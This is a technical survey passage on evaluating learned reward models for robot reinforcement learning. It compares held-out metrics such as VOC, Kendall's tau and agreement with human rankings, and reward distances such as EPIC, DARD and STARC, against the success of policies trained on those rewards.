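TOPReward's reward is the probability that a general vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the video shows a completed task. Wu and colleagues' eVTA₀ predicts the probability that an attempt will succeed. The three models' VOC scores are within 0.03 of each other, although one model ranks successes above failures almost perfectly and another does little better than chance. TOPReward's score of −0.81 means its predictions also rise while the task is being undone. eVTA₀ had an advantage in the last column because its training rollouts came from the same policy as the test rollouts.

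VOC can also score a good reward too low. Wu and colleagues trained another version of eVTA₀ by labelling every frame of an attempt with its final outcome. On LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, this version had a VOC of only 0.37 but a tau of 0.93. The chance of success doesn't have to rise steadily during a successful attempt, since it may stay flat while the arm approaches the object and jump when the gripper closes.

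Even a test on reversed videos covers only demonstrations that succeeded, and the errors people care about often happen while the task is still moving forward. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) filmed a robot that was supposed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high scores. In another video, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and two of the models kept raising their scores. In both videos, an object was moving towards its destination, as it would in a good attempt. A set of successful demonstrations contains no collisions or spills, so a VOC computed on it can't show whether the reward penalises them.

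### Agreement with human orderings

Tian and colleagues therefore tested the same models against people's judgements of real robots. The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites choose a task and run several policies on it without knowing which policy is which. An evaluator watches each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Within each task, the researchers took every pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether the sum of the model's rewards gave the same order. Their overall accuracy is

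$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

where |P_c| is the number of such pairs for task c, and D_c is the share that the model orders differently from the evaluator. Tasks with more pairs therefore count for more.

The three models build rewards in different ways. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress frame by frame. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. On picking up and placing objects, their rankings matched the human order on 72% to 77% of pairs. The match fell to the low or mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% on using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing gives 50%. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to a tau of 0.44 to 0.54 for pick-and-place and 0.04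 to 0.24 for tool use.

A reward that is good enough for moving blocks may therefore be nearly useless for wiping a board, and an average over all tasks would hide this. The study doesn't fully establish that the whole decline is due to the models. If most attempts at a hard task fail in similar ways, their human scores will be close together, and two people might also disagree about how to rank them. A second evaluator's scores for the same recordings would show how much agreement is possible. Without them, we can't tell whether 62% on tool use is far below that level or fairly close to it.

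### Do held-out scores predict policy success?

Two studies from 2026 measured this directly, and their answers look very different.

Lee and colleagues ran the RoboReward study in simulation, on three manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict progress labels, saved copies at several stages of training, and included the original model for comparison. They measured each copy's mean absolute error on held-out episodes, then used that copy as the reward for DSRL, an algorithm that improves a pretrained policy by steering the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. The accuracy of the reward correlated with the performance of the resulting policy (r = 0.83).

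Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also used DSRL, but on a real robot arm. They adapted Robometer separately with four kinds of recorded failure: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, rollouts of a pretrained policy, videos of a person's hands, and simulated copies of the scene. With the original Robometer, this gave five rewards, and they used each one to train a policy for each of three tasks: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. They ran 20 trials of each of the 15 policies in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which reward had been used to train each policy.

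Policies averaged 40% success with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, success correlated at 0.40 with Kendall's tau on the held-out rollouts and at 0.24 with AUROC. Only the original Robometer on the cup-stacking task scored badly on both held-out measures. It predicted about 0.5 progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Training on it reduced the policy's success from 45% to 5%. Among the better rewards, a higher score did not reliably indicate a better policy. On pouring, the reward adapted with simulated failures made predictions close to the original's, at least in the plotted example, but training on it led to 60% success, compared with 35% for the original.

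The results of Robometer's own ablation study, which removes parts of the training recipe one at a time, fall between these. Liang and colleagues trained three versions on LIBERO data. The first learned only to predict progress from 1,709 successful demonstrations. The second also learned from pairwise comparisons generated automatically from the same demonstrations, and the third added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested all three on attempts at LIBERO-90 tasks that the models had not seen.

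| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The gap in the last column is the average final score of successful attempts minus that of failed ones. Adding comparisons lowered VOC but raised tau and doubled the gap, so an evaluator who looked only at VOC would have rejected the change.

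Liang and colleagues then used these rewards to train policies from scratch on two of the unseen tasks, with five runs for each reward. Policies trained with the best-scoring reward learned faster than those trained with the other two, and two to four times as fast as policies that received only a success signal. They chose tasks on which the success signal alone eventually leads to nearly 100% success, so the experiment compares learning speed rather than final success. The results support the link between held-out scores and policy learning, but three rewards and two tasks are too few to show how strong it is.

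In a user study of hand-written rewards, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All of them saw an expert's preferences between pairs of clips and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient after every change. Policies trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but people who tried to raise the coefficient seemed to end up with more useful rewards.

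### High scores that led to poor policies

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that training a reward model on pairs of attempts gave it nearly perfect pairwise accuracy but did not improve the policies trained with it. They compared several versions of the model by using each to train policies on four LIBERO tasks. One version had an output that predicted progress and a separate output that chose the better of two attempts. On held-out pairs from the four tasks, the second output picked the successful attempt 98.3% of the time. Policies trained with this version had an average success rate of 19.4% over the course of training, compared with 19.6% for a version that had never learned from pairs. The average was 36.7% for a version that had learned from moments when an attempt stalls or loses progress.

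The 98.3% was measured on the comparison output, but the policy's reward came from the progress output. A held-out test has to use the same output, camera views and number of frames as policy training will. The order in which the two attempts are shown can also affect the result. Over all ten tasks in the benchmark, the comparison output was right on 92.6% of pairs when the successful attempt came first and 99.3% when it came second, so an evaluator should run each pair in both orders.

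Nie and colleagues trained another version only on the direction of changes within an attempt. It had the opposite problem: its scores were in fairly good order, but their scale was useless. In 59% of the comparisons, more than for any other version, it gave a lower score after the robot had lost progress. But all its predictions lay between roughly 0.001 and 0.005. Policies trained with it averaged 8.3% success, compared with 14.9% for policies that received only the simulator's success signal.

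Scale mattered here because the policy received the simulator's success signal plus the learned reward at a fixed weight. Changes of a few thousandths in the learned reward add very little next to a success signal of 1. Pairwise accuracy, tau and AUROC don't depend on scale, so they can't reveal this fault, but printing the range of scores within each attempt can.

### Why the correlations differ

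The rewards in the RoboReward study ranged from a model with no training for the task to a fully trained one. The real-robot study compared a strong pretrained model with four adapted versions of it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues chose each adapted version because it did best on the held-out rollouts. This selection reduces the variation among the rewards, which tends to weaken correlations, just as height predicts success at basketball much less well among professional players than in the general population.

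A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. If the correlation over a wide range is r, and the spread of reward quality shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With r = 0.83 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.41. Nobody has measured u for these two studies, which also used different measures of accuracy, so the calculation shows only that a narrower range could account for the whole difference.

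Success rates measured on the real robot are also noisy. With 20 trials and a true rate near 60%, the measured rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and random error in either quantity pulls a correlation towards zero. All five learned rewards were also paired with a human success label on the real robot, and this correct signal probably narrowed the differences between the policies. The held-out rollouts came from two policies other than the one the rewards later trained.

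With only 15 combinations, the correlation estimates are very imprecise. The usual approximation takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, which is 0.42 for r = 0.40, and gives it a standard error of 1/√(15 − 3), or 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.76. For the AUROC correlation of 0.24, the interval is about −0.31 to 0.67. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship as well as with a fairly strong one.

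Even these intervals are calculated as if the 15 observations were independent. The observations come from five rewards, all started from the same model and each tested on the same three tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A correlation over all the tasks also partly reflects which tasks are easy. Removing a lid was easy with every reward, with success rates from 70% to 100%, while stacking cups was hard. Someone choosing a reward for one task instead needs to know which reward is better on that task.

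Together, the results justify using held-out scores to reject a bad reward, but a difference in tau as small as 0.70 versus 0.65 is not enough to choose between two good ones.

### Why a small average error can still cost a lot

There is also a mathematical reason why a low held-out error need not lead to a good policy. The error is an average over the behaviour in the recordings, and the trained policy will behave differently. Let D(s) be the share of held-out attempts that show behaviour s, π(s) the share of the policy's own attempts that do, and e(s) the error of the learned reward on that behaviour. Then

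$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; \left(\max_s \frac{\pi(s)}{D(s)}\right)\sum_s D(s)\,e(s)$$

The sum on the left is the error on what the policy does, and the sum on the right is the held-out error. The factor between them is large if the policy often does something that is rare in the recordings.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 recordings of a robot putting a cup in a box. In 10 of them, the robot holds the cup above the box and never lets go. The learned reward gives these 10 failures a score of 1, the same as a success, and scores the other 990 attempts perfectly. Its mean absolute error is 0.01, and if half of the 990 are successes, its AUROC is 0.99. Now suppose a policy trained on this reward learns to hover above the box every time, since hovering scores as high as letting go and may well be easier to learn. The policy gets a perfect learned score but never completes the task. Hovering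 is 1/0.01 = 100 times as common in its behaviour as in the recordings, so the reward's error on that behaviour is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Policy training makes such cases more likely than chance would, because it searches for behaviour with a high learned reward. If the reward for some behaviour is too high, training steers the policy towards it, whereas a reward that is too low may only lead the policy to avoid a good option.

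A policy's regret is the true return it loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the oracle reward, and a small error in the learned scores limits it. Suppose a policy fully optimises the learned reward, and the learned and true average scores differ by at most δ for both this policy and the truly best one. The best policy's learned score is then at most δ below its true score. The trained policy's learned score is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true score is at most δ below its own learned score. Its regret is therefore at most 2δ.

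With a factor of 100, keeping δ below 0.05 requires a held-out error below 0.0005, far lower than any reward model discussed here achieves. If the recordings contain no example of hovering, the factor is infinite and there is no guarantee, however low the error is.

More recordings of the same kind reduce the uncertainty in the held-out score but don't change this factor. It falls when the recordings also include behaviour that a policy might discover, such as near misses, objects held in the right place but never released, and attempts at the wrong task. Rollouts from a policy trained briefly on the learned reward are especially useful because they show what that reward encourages.

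## Measuring the distance to the oracle reward directly

An evaluator who has an oracle reward can also compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. The result is a reward distance, a number that should be near zero when the two rewards lead to the same behaviour and large when they don't. The calculation depends on the form of the learned reward.

### Rewards that are weighted sums

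Some robots learn a reward that adds up a few features of a path, such as its length or how close it comes to people. The reward of path T is

$$R(T) = w_1\phi_1(T) + w_2\phi_2(T) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(T)$$

where φᵢ(T) is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The robot estimates the weights from a person's answers, and a planner then finds the path with the highest reward.

In a simulation, the evaluator sets the user's true weights and can compare the robot's estimate with them. *Alignment* treats each list of weights as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

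$$\alpha = \frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}$$

Here ŵ is the learned list and w* is the true one. Alignment is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, and it shouldn't, because doubling every weight doesn't change the best path.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) defines a second measure alongside alignment, the relative reward. This is the true reward of the path planned with the learned weights, divided by the true reward of the best path. A robot can have high alignment and still have a low relative reward.

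### Two estimates with the same alignment

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a small path-planning example. A robot moves towards a goal at constant speed and can choose, within limits, how tightly it turns. The user prefers short paths with low squared jerk, which measures how abruptly the motion changes, and gives path length and squared jerk a weight of 0.5 each.

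The user gives length and jerk a weight of 0.5 each. Estimate A gives length 0.4 and jerk 0.6, and estimate B does the reverse. Both estimates have an alignment of 0.5 / (0.721 × 0.707) = 0.98 with the user's weights, and both have the same mean squared error. But the planner finds different paths with them, and the user's loss from each estimate depends on the scene.

| Estimate | Alignment | Regret in first scene | Regret in second scene |
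|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

In the first scene, estimate B has more than six times the regret of estimate A. In the second, the goal is somewhere else, and only B leads to exactly the path the user wants. Alignment can't distinguish the two estimates, and regret in the first scene is lower for A, even though A does worse in the second.

This happens because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small change in a weight often has no effect, but at some value the planner switches to a different path, for instance to the other side of an obstacle. Alignment measures how far the weights are from the true ones but not whether a switch lies in between, and the weights at which the planner switches differ from scene to scene.

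Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved two worst-case results. The first is that regret has no upper limit, however close the alignment is to 1, as long as it is below 1. Suppose path X is 12 metres shorter than path Y but has 10 more units of squared jerk. The user prefers X by 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. Under estimate A, Y is better by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so the robot takes Y and the regret is 1. If both differences are 100 times larger, the regret is 100, but the alignment is still 0.98.

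The second result is that however close to 1 the relative reward is in the training scene, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in another scene. A robot that behaves well when tested in one kitchen may therefore behave badly in another.

Alignment also depends on the units of the features. If the evaluator measures length in centimetres instead of metres, the weights on length have to be 100 times smaller to describe the same preferences. Estimate A's alignment then rises from 0.98 to 0.99999, although the robot takes the same paths. Evaluators therefore need to put features on a common scale before comparing alignment scores.

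### How often alignment misleads

To see whether these failures were common, Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations on three robot problems. They drew a set of 100 random lists of weights, picked some as the true preferences of simulated users, and treated every list in the set as a possible estimate of those preferences. They repeated this with 40 random sets. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation for each problem, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

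| Problem | Features | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving among people | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

The averages combine very different cases. For some users and scenes, the relative reward rose almost linearly with alignment. In easy scenes, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 already led to nearly ideal paths, so alignment understated their quality. In other cases alignment overstated quality. For one user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 got less than a quarter of the way up the normalised reward scale. In a fourth group of cases, alignment and relative reward showed hardly any relationship.

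These correlations come from random estimates, and the experiment involved no robot learning. Estimates from a real learning algorithm would probably lie closer to the true weights, where the relationship could be stronger or weaker. The planning problems were also fairly simple. Still, the results are a good reason to use alignment only to check whether an algorithm recovers the weights, and to measure relative reward in several scenes to check whether the robot behaves well.

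### EPIC, a distance for neural rewards

Alignment doesn't work for a neural network reward, because no single parameter stands for a feature such as path length, and two networks can compute the same reward with completely different parameters. The evaluator has to compare the networks' outputs instead.

We can compare two rewards by scoring the same steps with both and correlating the results. But potential shaping, which adds a difference in potential to each step's reward without changing the best policy, can make two equivalent rewards look unrelated. Gleave and colleagues solved this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the shaping before comparing the rewards.

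EPIC works on transitions. A transition is one step of behaviour, in which the robot is in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s′. The first stage converts each reward into a canonical form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma M_0$$

M(x) is the average reward of transitions that start in state x, with the action and next state drawn at random. M₀ is the average of M(x) when x is drawn at random from the same states. The formula therefore adds a correction for the state where a transition ends and subtracts one for the state where it starts. The last term is the same for every transition.

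We can see why shaping disappears by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward everywhere and working out how each term changes. Let m be the average potential of a random state.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γ × average from s′ | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| − average from s | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γ × overall average | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

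The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation is unaffected if one reward is a positive multiple of the other, so scale drops out too. The third stage turns the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. The scale is not linear, and a correlation of 0.99 already gives a distance of 0.07, while 0.9 gives 0.22. Two unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 is a poor result even though it is halfway along the scale.

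### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a gripper is either far from a cup or near it, so there are four possible transitions. The oracle reward is 1 for each step that ends near the cup. Learned reward P is 2 for each step that starts near the cup, and learned reward Q is 1 only for moving from far to near. Both states are equally likely in the averages, all four transitions count equally, and γ is 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

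| Transition | Oracle | P | Q | Canonical oracle | Canonical P | Canonical Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far → far | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| far → near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| near → far | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| near → near | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

P's canonical value for the move from far to near is 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. The move itself has a reward of 0. Rewards average 2 for transitions that start near the cup, 0 for those that start far from it, and 1 across all four.

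Before this conversion, P has a correlation of 0 with the oracle and Q has one of 0.58, so Q looks better. Afterwards, P has a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, while Q has a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71. The second ranking is right, because P rewards the gripper for staying near the cup, as the oracle does but one step later, while Q rewards it for repeatedly leaving and coming back.

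Many robot reward models score only the state the robot has reached. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) shows that for such rewards, EPIC's conversion only subtracts the average reward. If the oracle also depends only on that state, EPIC is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, expressed on a different scale.

### What a low EPIC distance guarantees

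Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the oracle reward. K is a coverage factor like the one for held-out errors: if either reward's optimal policy makes some transition 100 times as often as it appears in the chosen set, K is at least 100.

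The bound is loose. If every oracle reward is either −1 or 1 and γ is 0.99, regret can't exceed 200, the difference between always getting 1 and always getting −1. With perfect coverage (K = 1), the bound falls below 200 only if the distance is under 0.125. With K = 100, the distance has to be under 0.00125, which is smaller than the distance for any learned reward in the next table. The bound proves that regret shrinks to zero with the distance, but it will rarely give an evaluator a useful limit on regret.

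Gleave and colleagues also tested the distance on a simulated maze, in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They compared four learned rewards with the oracle. One came from fitting the oracle's values directly, one from preferences, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. They added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to make the distance misleading. It matches the oracle everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the oracle on transitions from three sources, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward.

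| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to oracle values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the oracle reward had a return of −5.2. Learned rewards with a low distance to the oracle produced policies with good returns, whichever transitions the researchers used. The distances also predicted returns in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

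Mirage shows how much the choice of transitions can matter. The expert goes straight to the goal and almost never comes near the false one, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on the expert's transitions. But a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Mixing expert and random transitions exposes the problem, because the expert's moves get the point around the wall and the random moves take it off the direct route. Gleave and colleagues recommend transitions that broadly cover what could plausibly happen, without wasting samples on what couldn't.

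### DARD leaves out the impossible

EPIC does not follow that advice when it computes its averages. It pairs each state with a randomly drawn next state, so most of the pairs are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such step appears in the training data, so a learned reward's value for it is arbitrary, and EPIC includes that value in the comparison.

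Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces the random next states with ones that the robot could reach:

$$C_T(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma N(s') - N(s) - \gamma L(s,s')$$

N(x) is the average reward of the steps that the robot could take from state x with a random action. L(s, s′) is the average reward for going from a state that it could reach from s to one that it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the other two stages are the same as in EPIC. The robot can't always go directly from the first state in L to the second, but the two are close together, so the learned reward is evaluated on transitions close to those it was trained on.

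DARD needs a model that predicts the next state, either the simulator or a learned one. If collisions were so rare in the training data that a learned model never predicts one, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent even though they score collisions differently, unless the chosen transitions include collisions. EPIC, by contrast, also compares rewards on transitions that are impossible now but might become possible if the environment changed.

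Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to bring its tip to a target. These figures use transitions from a random policy:

| Learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to oracle values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted, with randomly recombined transitions | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

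EPIC places the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the oracle than the first fitted reward, yet the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly. The middle row supports the explanation. After training on recombined transitions, the network gave sensible values to impossible steps, and the EPIC distance fell from 0.182 to 0.027, but the policy's return barely changed.

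Wulfe and colleagues conclude that DARD predicts policy performance significantly better than EPIC for learned rewards. Their evidence supports DARD's ordering of the rewards more than the size of its distances. In one of their two main environments, DARD's values for the first and last rewards differ by only 0.014, while the returns differ by about 50. In the other, all the policies did about equally well. Each environment had only three learned rewards. They also generated 128 hand-written rewards for Reacher with random weights, and a low DARD distance generally went with a high return. Much of that pattern came from the sign of a single weight, because the robot learned to stay away from the target when that weight was negative.

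DARD has a weakness that matters especially for robots. It compares each transition with others that could happen at almost the same moment. If a robot moves only a millimetre per step and its reward changes smoothly with distance, all those transitions have nearly the same reward, and the DARD distance mostly reflects noise in the learned reward. In the maze from the EPIC study, a reward fitted to the oracle had a DARD distance of 0.195 but an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

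### STARC adds a lower bound

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) instead start by asking how much true return the robot could lose if training moved it from one policy to any other that the learned reward rates at least as highly. This covers partly trained policies as well as optimal ones.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that, like EPIC, ignore differences in shaping and scale. Unlike EPIC, they also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as its expected value stays the same. For example, suppose a grasp from a certain position succeeds half the time. One reward gives 1 for each successful grasp, and another gives 0.5 for each attempt from that position, whatever happens. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so a STARC distance treats them as equivalent.

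One way to compute the standard form is to fix a policy π and replace each reward by

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where V^π(s) is the return that π can expect from state s. The result is how much better it is to take action a first and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The evaluator computes this for both rewards, divides each by its overall size and measures how far apart they are.

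Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any STARC distance d, changing to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward reduces the true return by at most U × d times the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. They also proved that some such change reduces it by at least L × d times that gap, where U and L are positive constants. A small distance is therefore enough for safety. It is also necessary, because a large distance guarantees that a harmful change of this kind exists, although training may not find it.

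EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its bound grows with the size of the rewards rather than with the gap between the best and worst returns. A reward can contain large values that no choice of policy affects, and these make the bound large even when the gap is small.

In small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Changing the details of the calculation had a larger effect than switching between these methods. When they kept EPIC's way of removing shaping but measured size and distance differently, the correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

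The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm has infinitely many. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their estimate was about 0.9 for a shaped copy of the oracle, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the oracle with its sign reversed, whose true distance is 2. A random reward came out at 1.38. The order is right, but the estimates at both ends are too close to the middle of the scale. It is therefore hard to judge a reward's quality from an estimate of 0.9 alone.

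Other versions of the distance use other scales. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves it, so that 0 means the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. The paper places unrelated rewards near 0.5, but two vectors of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, which gives a halved distance of 0.71, the same as for EPIC. An evaluator can avoid confusion by measuring how far a few random rewards are from the oracle in the same environment and reporting those distances next to the learned reward's.

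### When most transitions are missing

Recorded behaviour contains only a small part of what could happen. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrate this with a 10 × 10 grid. There are at least 10,000 pairs of starting and destination squares, but a robot that can move only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of these moves.

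EPIC has a problem if the evaluator has only the logged rewards and can't query the reward function about other transitions. Its shaping terms cancel because it averages over the same set of next states from every state. In a sparse log, each state has its own few next states, so the averages no longer match and some of the shaping remains as noise.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the canonical form to reduce this leftover. They tested it in seven domains, including the Robomimic manipulation tasks. In one experiment they inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distance to identify which agent each reward came from. With SRRD, rewards from the same agent came out closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than with the earlier distances. This makes SRRD useful for telling behaviours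 apart, but the result doesn't show that a lower SRRD distance leads to a better policy.

They also object to the amount of computing STARC needs. Its standard form uses the expected return from every state, and estimating those returns can take as much computing as training a policy, which the distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A larger test found almost no link

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured EPIC distances for many more rewards, all of them programs written by language models. The study used ten Meta-World tasks and four simple movement tasks from MuJoCo. Four of its methods each ran ten searches on every task, with five rounds per search. After each round, the researchers measured the distance between the best reward so far and the simulator's reference reward.

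The learned rewards were much closer to the oracle reward than random rewards were. Their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on MuJoCo, compared with 0.74. But among the learned rewards, distance barely predicted which ones produced good policies. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

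More rounds of search didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference either. Of the 40 combinations of method and task on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly from the first round to the last in only one and rose in ten.

Several things could explain why the earlier studies found a link and this one didn't.

**The choice of transitions.** The 1,024 transitions came from a policy that already did the task well. A new policy starts by moving the arm aimlessly, far from the object, and whether it ever learns depends on the reward it gets there. The comparison included few transitions of that kind. Mirage had its lowest distance on an expert's transitions for the same reason.

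EPIC compares the behaviour that two rewards ultimately favour, but doesn't measure how easy they are to learn from. A reward that is zero until the task is complete and a shaped version that guides the arm towards the object have a distance of 0, but with limited training only the second may produce a working policy. A reward can also train a robot well despite being far from the oracle. Reward Q in the worked example is as far from the oracle as an unrelated reward, yet it sends the gripper to the cup every time. A policy like Q's would get a perfect score on Meta-World's single-step test of success.

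Kim and colleagues met a related problem when they used EPIC distance as an objective to train a video reward model to match labels for the subtask the robot has reached. They warn that minimising the distance alone can produce a reward that doesn't reflect progress within a subtask, because the labels don't change there. They added a second objective that makes the reward rise over the course of an expert demonstration.

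The maze study included rewards with distances from 0.03 to 0.93, and the small random environments included rewards of every quality. The programs covered a narrower range, because they were all reasonable attempts at the task and the researchers kept only the best from each round. As with held-out scores, a correlation shrinks when the candidates are similar. EPIC might have separated these programs from random rewards quite well.

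A reward written as code uses exact quantities, such as the distance between gripper and object, so its formula means the same thing in states that nobody has recorded. A neural network fitted to preferences can be wildly wrong in such states. EPIC distance might predict policy results better for learned rewards than for coded ones, because some learned rewards are bad enough to stand out. It might also predict them worse, because EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible steps. The maze and Reacher studies each tested only one kind of reward learned from preferences, which is far too few to decide between these possibilities.

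The result shows that a reward can be moderately far from the reference and still train a good policy, so that distance alone isn't enough reason to reject it. It doesn't show that EPIC fails for preference learning.

### Using a distance in practice

A distance is most useful for finding where two rewards disagree. The evaluator can convert both to canonical form, put them on the same scale and watch the transitions where they differ most. The disagreement matters if these transitions show the robot pressing too hard on an object, but probably doesn't if they show steps that no robot could take.

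It helps to repeat the calculation with transitions from a random policy, a competent policy and a policy partly trained on the learned reward. If the distance is low on the competent policy's transitions but high on the others, the learned reward may contain something like Mirage's false goal.

A learned reward can also be compared with a reward other than an oracle. Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing a newly retrained reward with an older version that has already worked well. A small distance supports continuing with the new version, and a large one is a reason to inspect it before any robot uses it. Gleave and colleagues point out that when querying the oracle takes a lot of resources, an evaluator can build a less demanding stand-in once and compare every later reward with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the oracle and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned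 reward is within 0.15 of the oracle.

An evaluator can also avoid canonical forms by comparing whole attempts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to a learned and a true reward, because training policies in its environments would have taken too many resources. The coefficient compares how the two rewards rank all the recorded attempts, whereas a trained policy only shows what happens at the top of the learned ranking. It requires neither teleporting robots nor a model of the next state, but it can only detect errors that change the order of the recorded attempts.

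## Following success and reward stability during training

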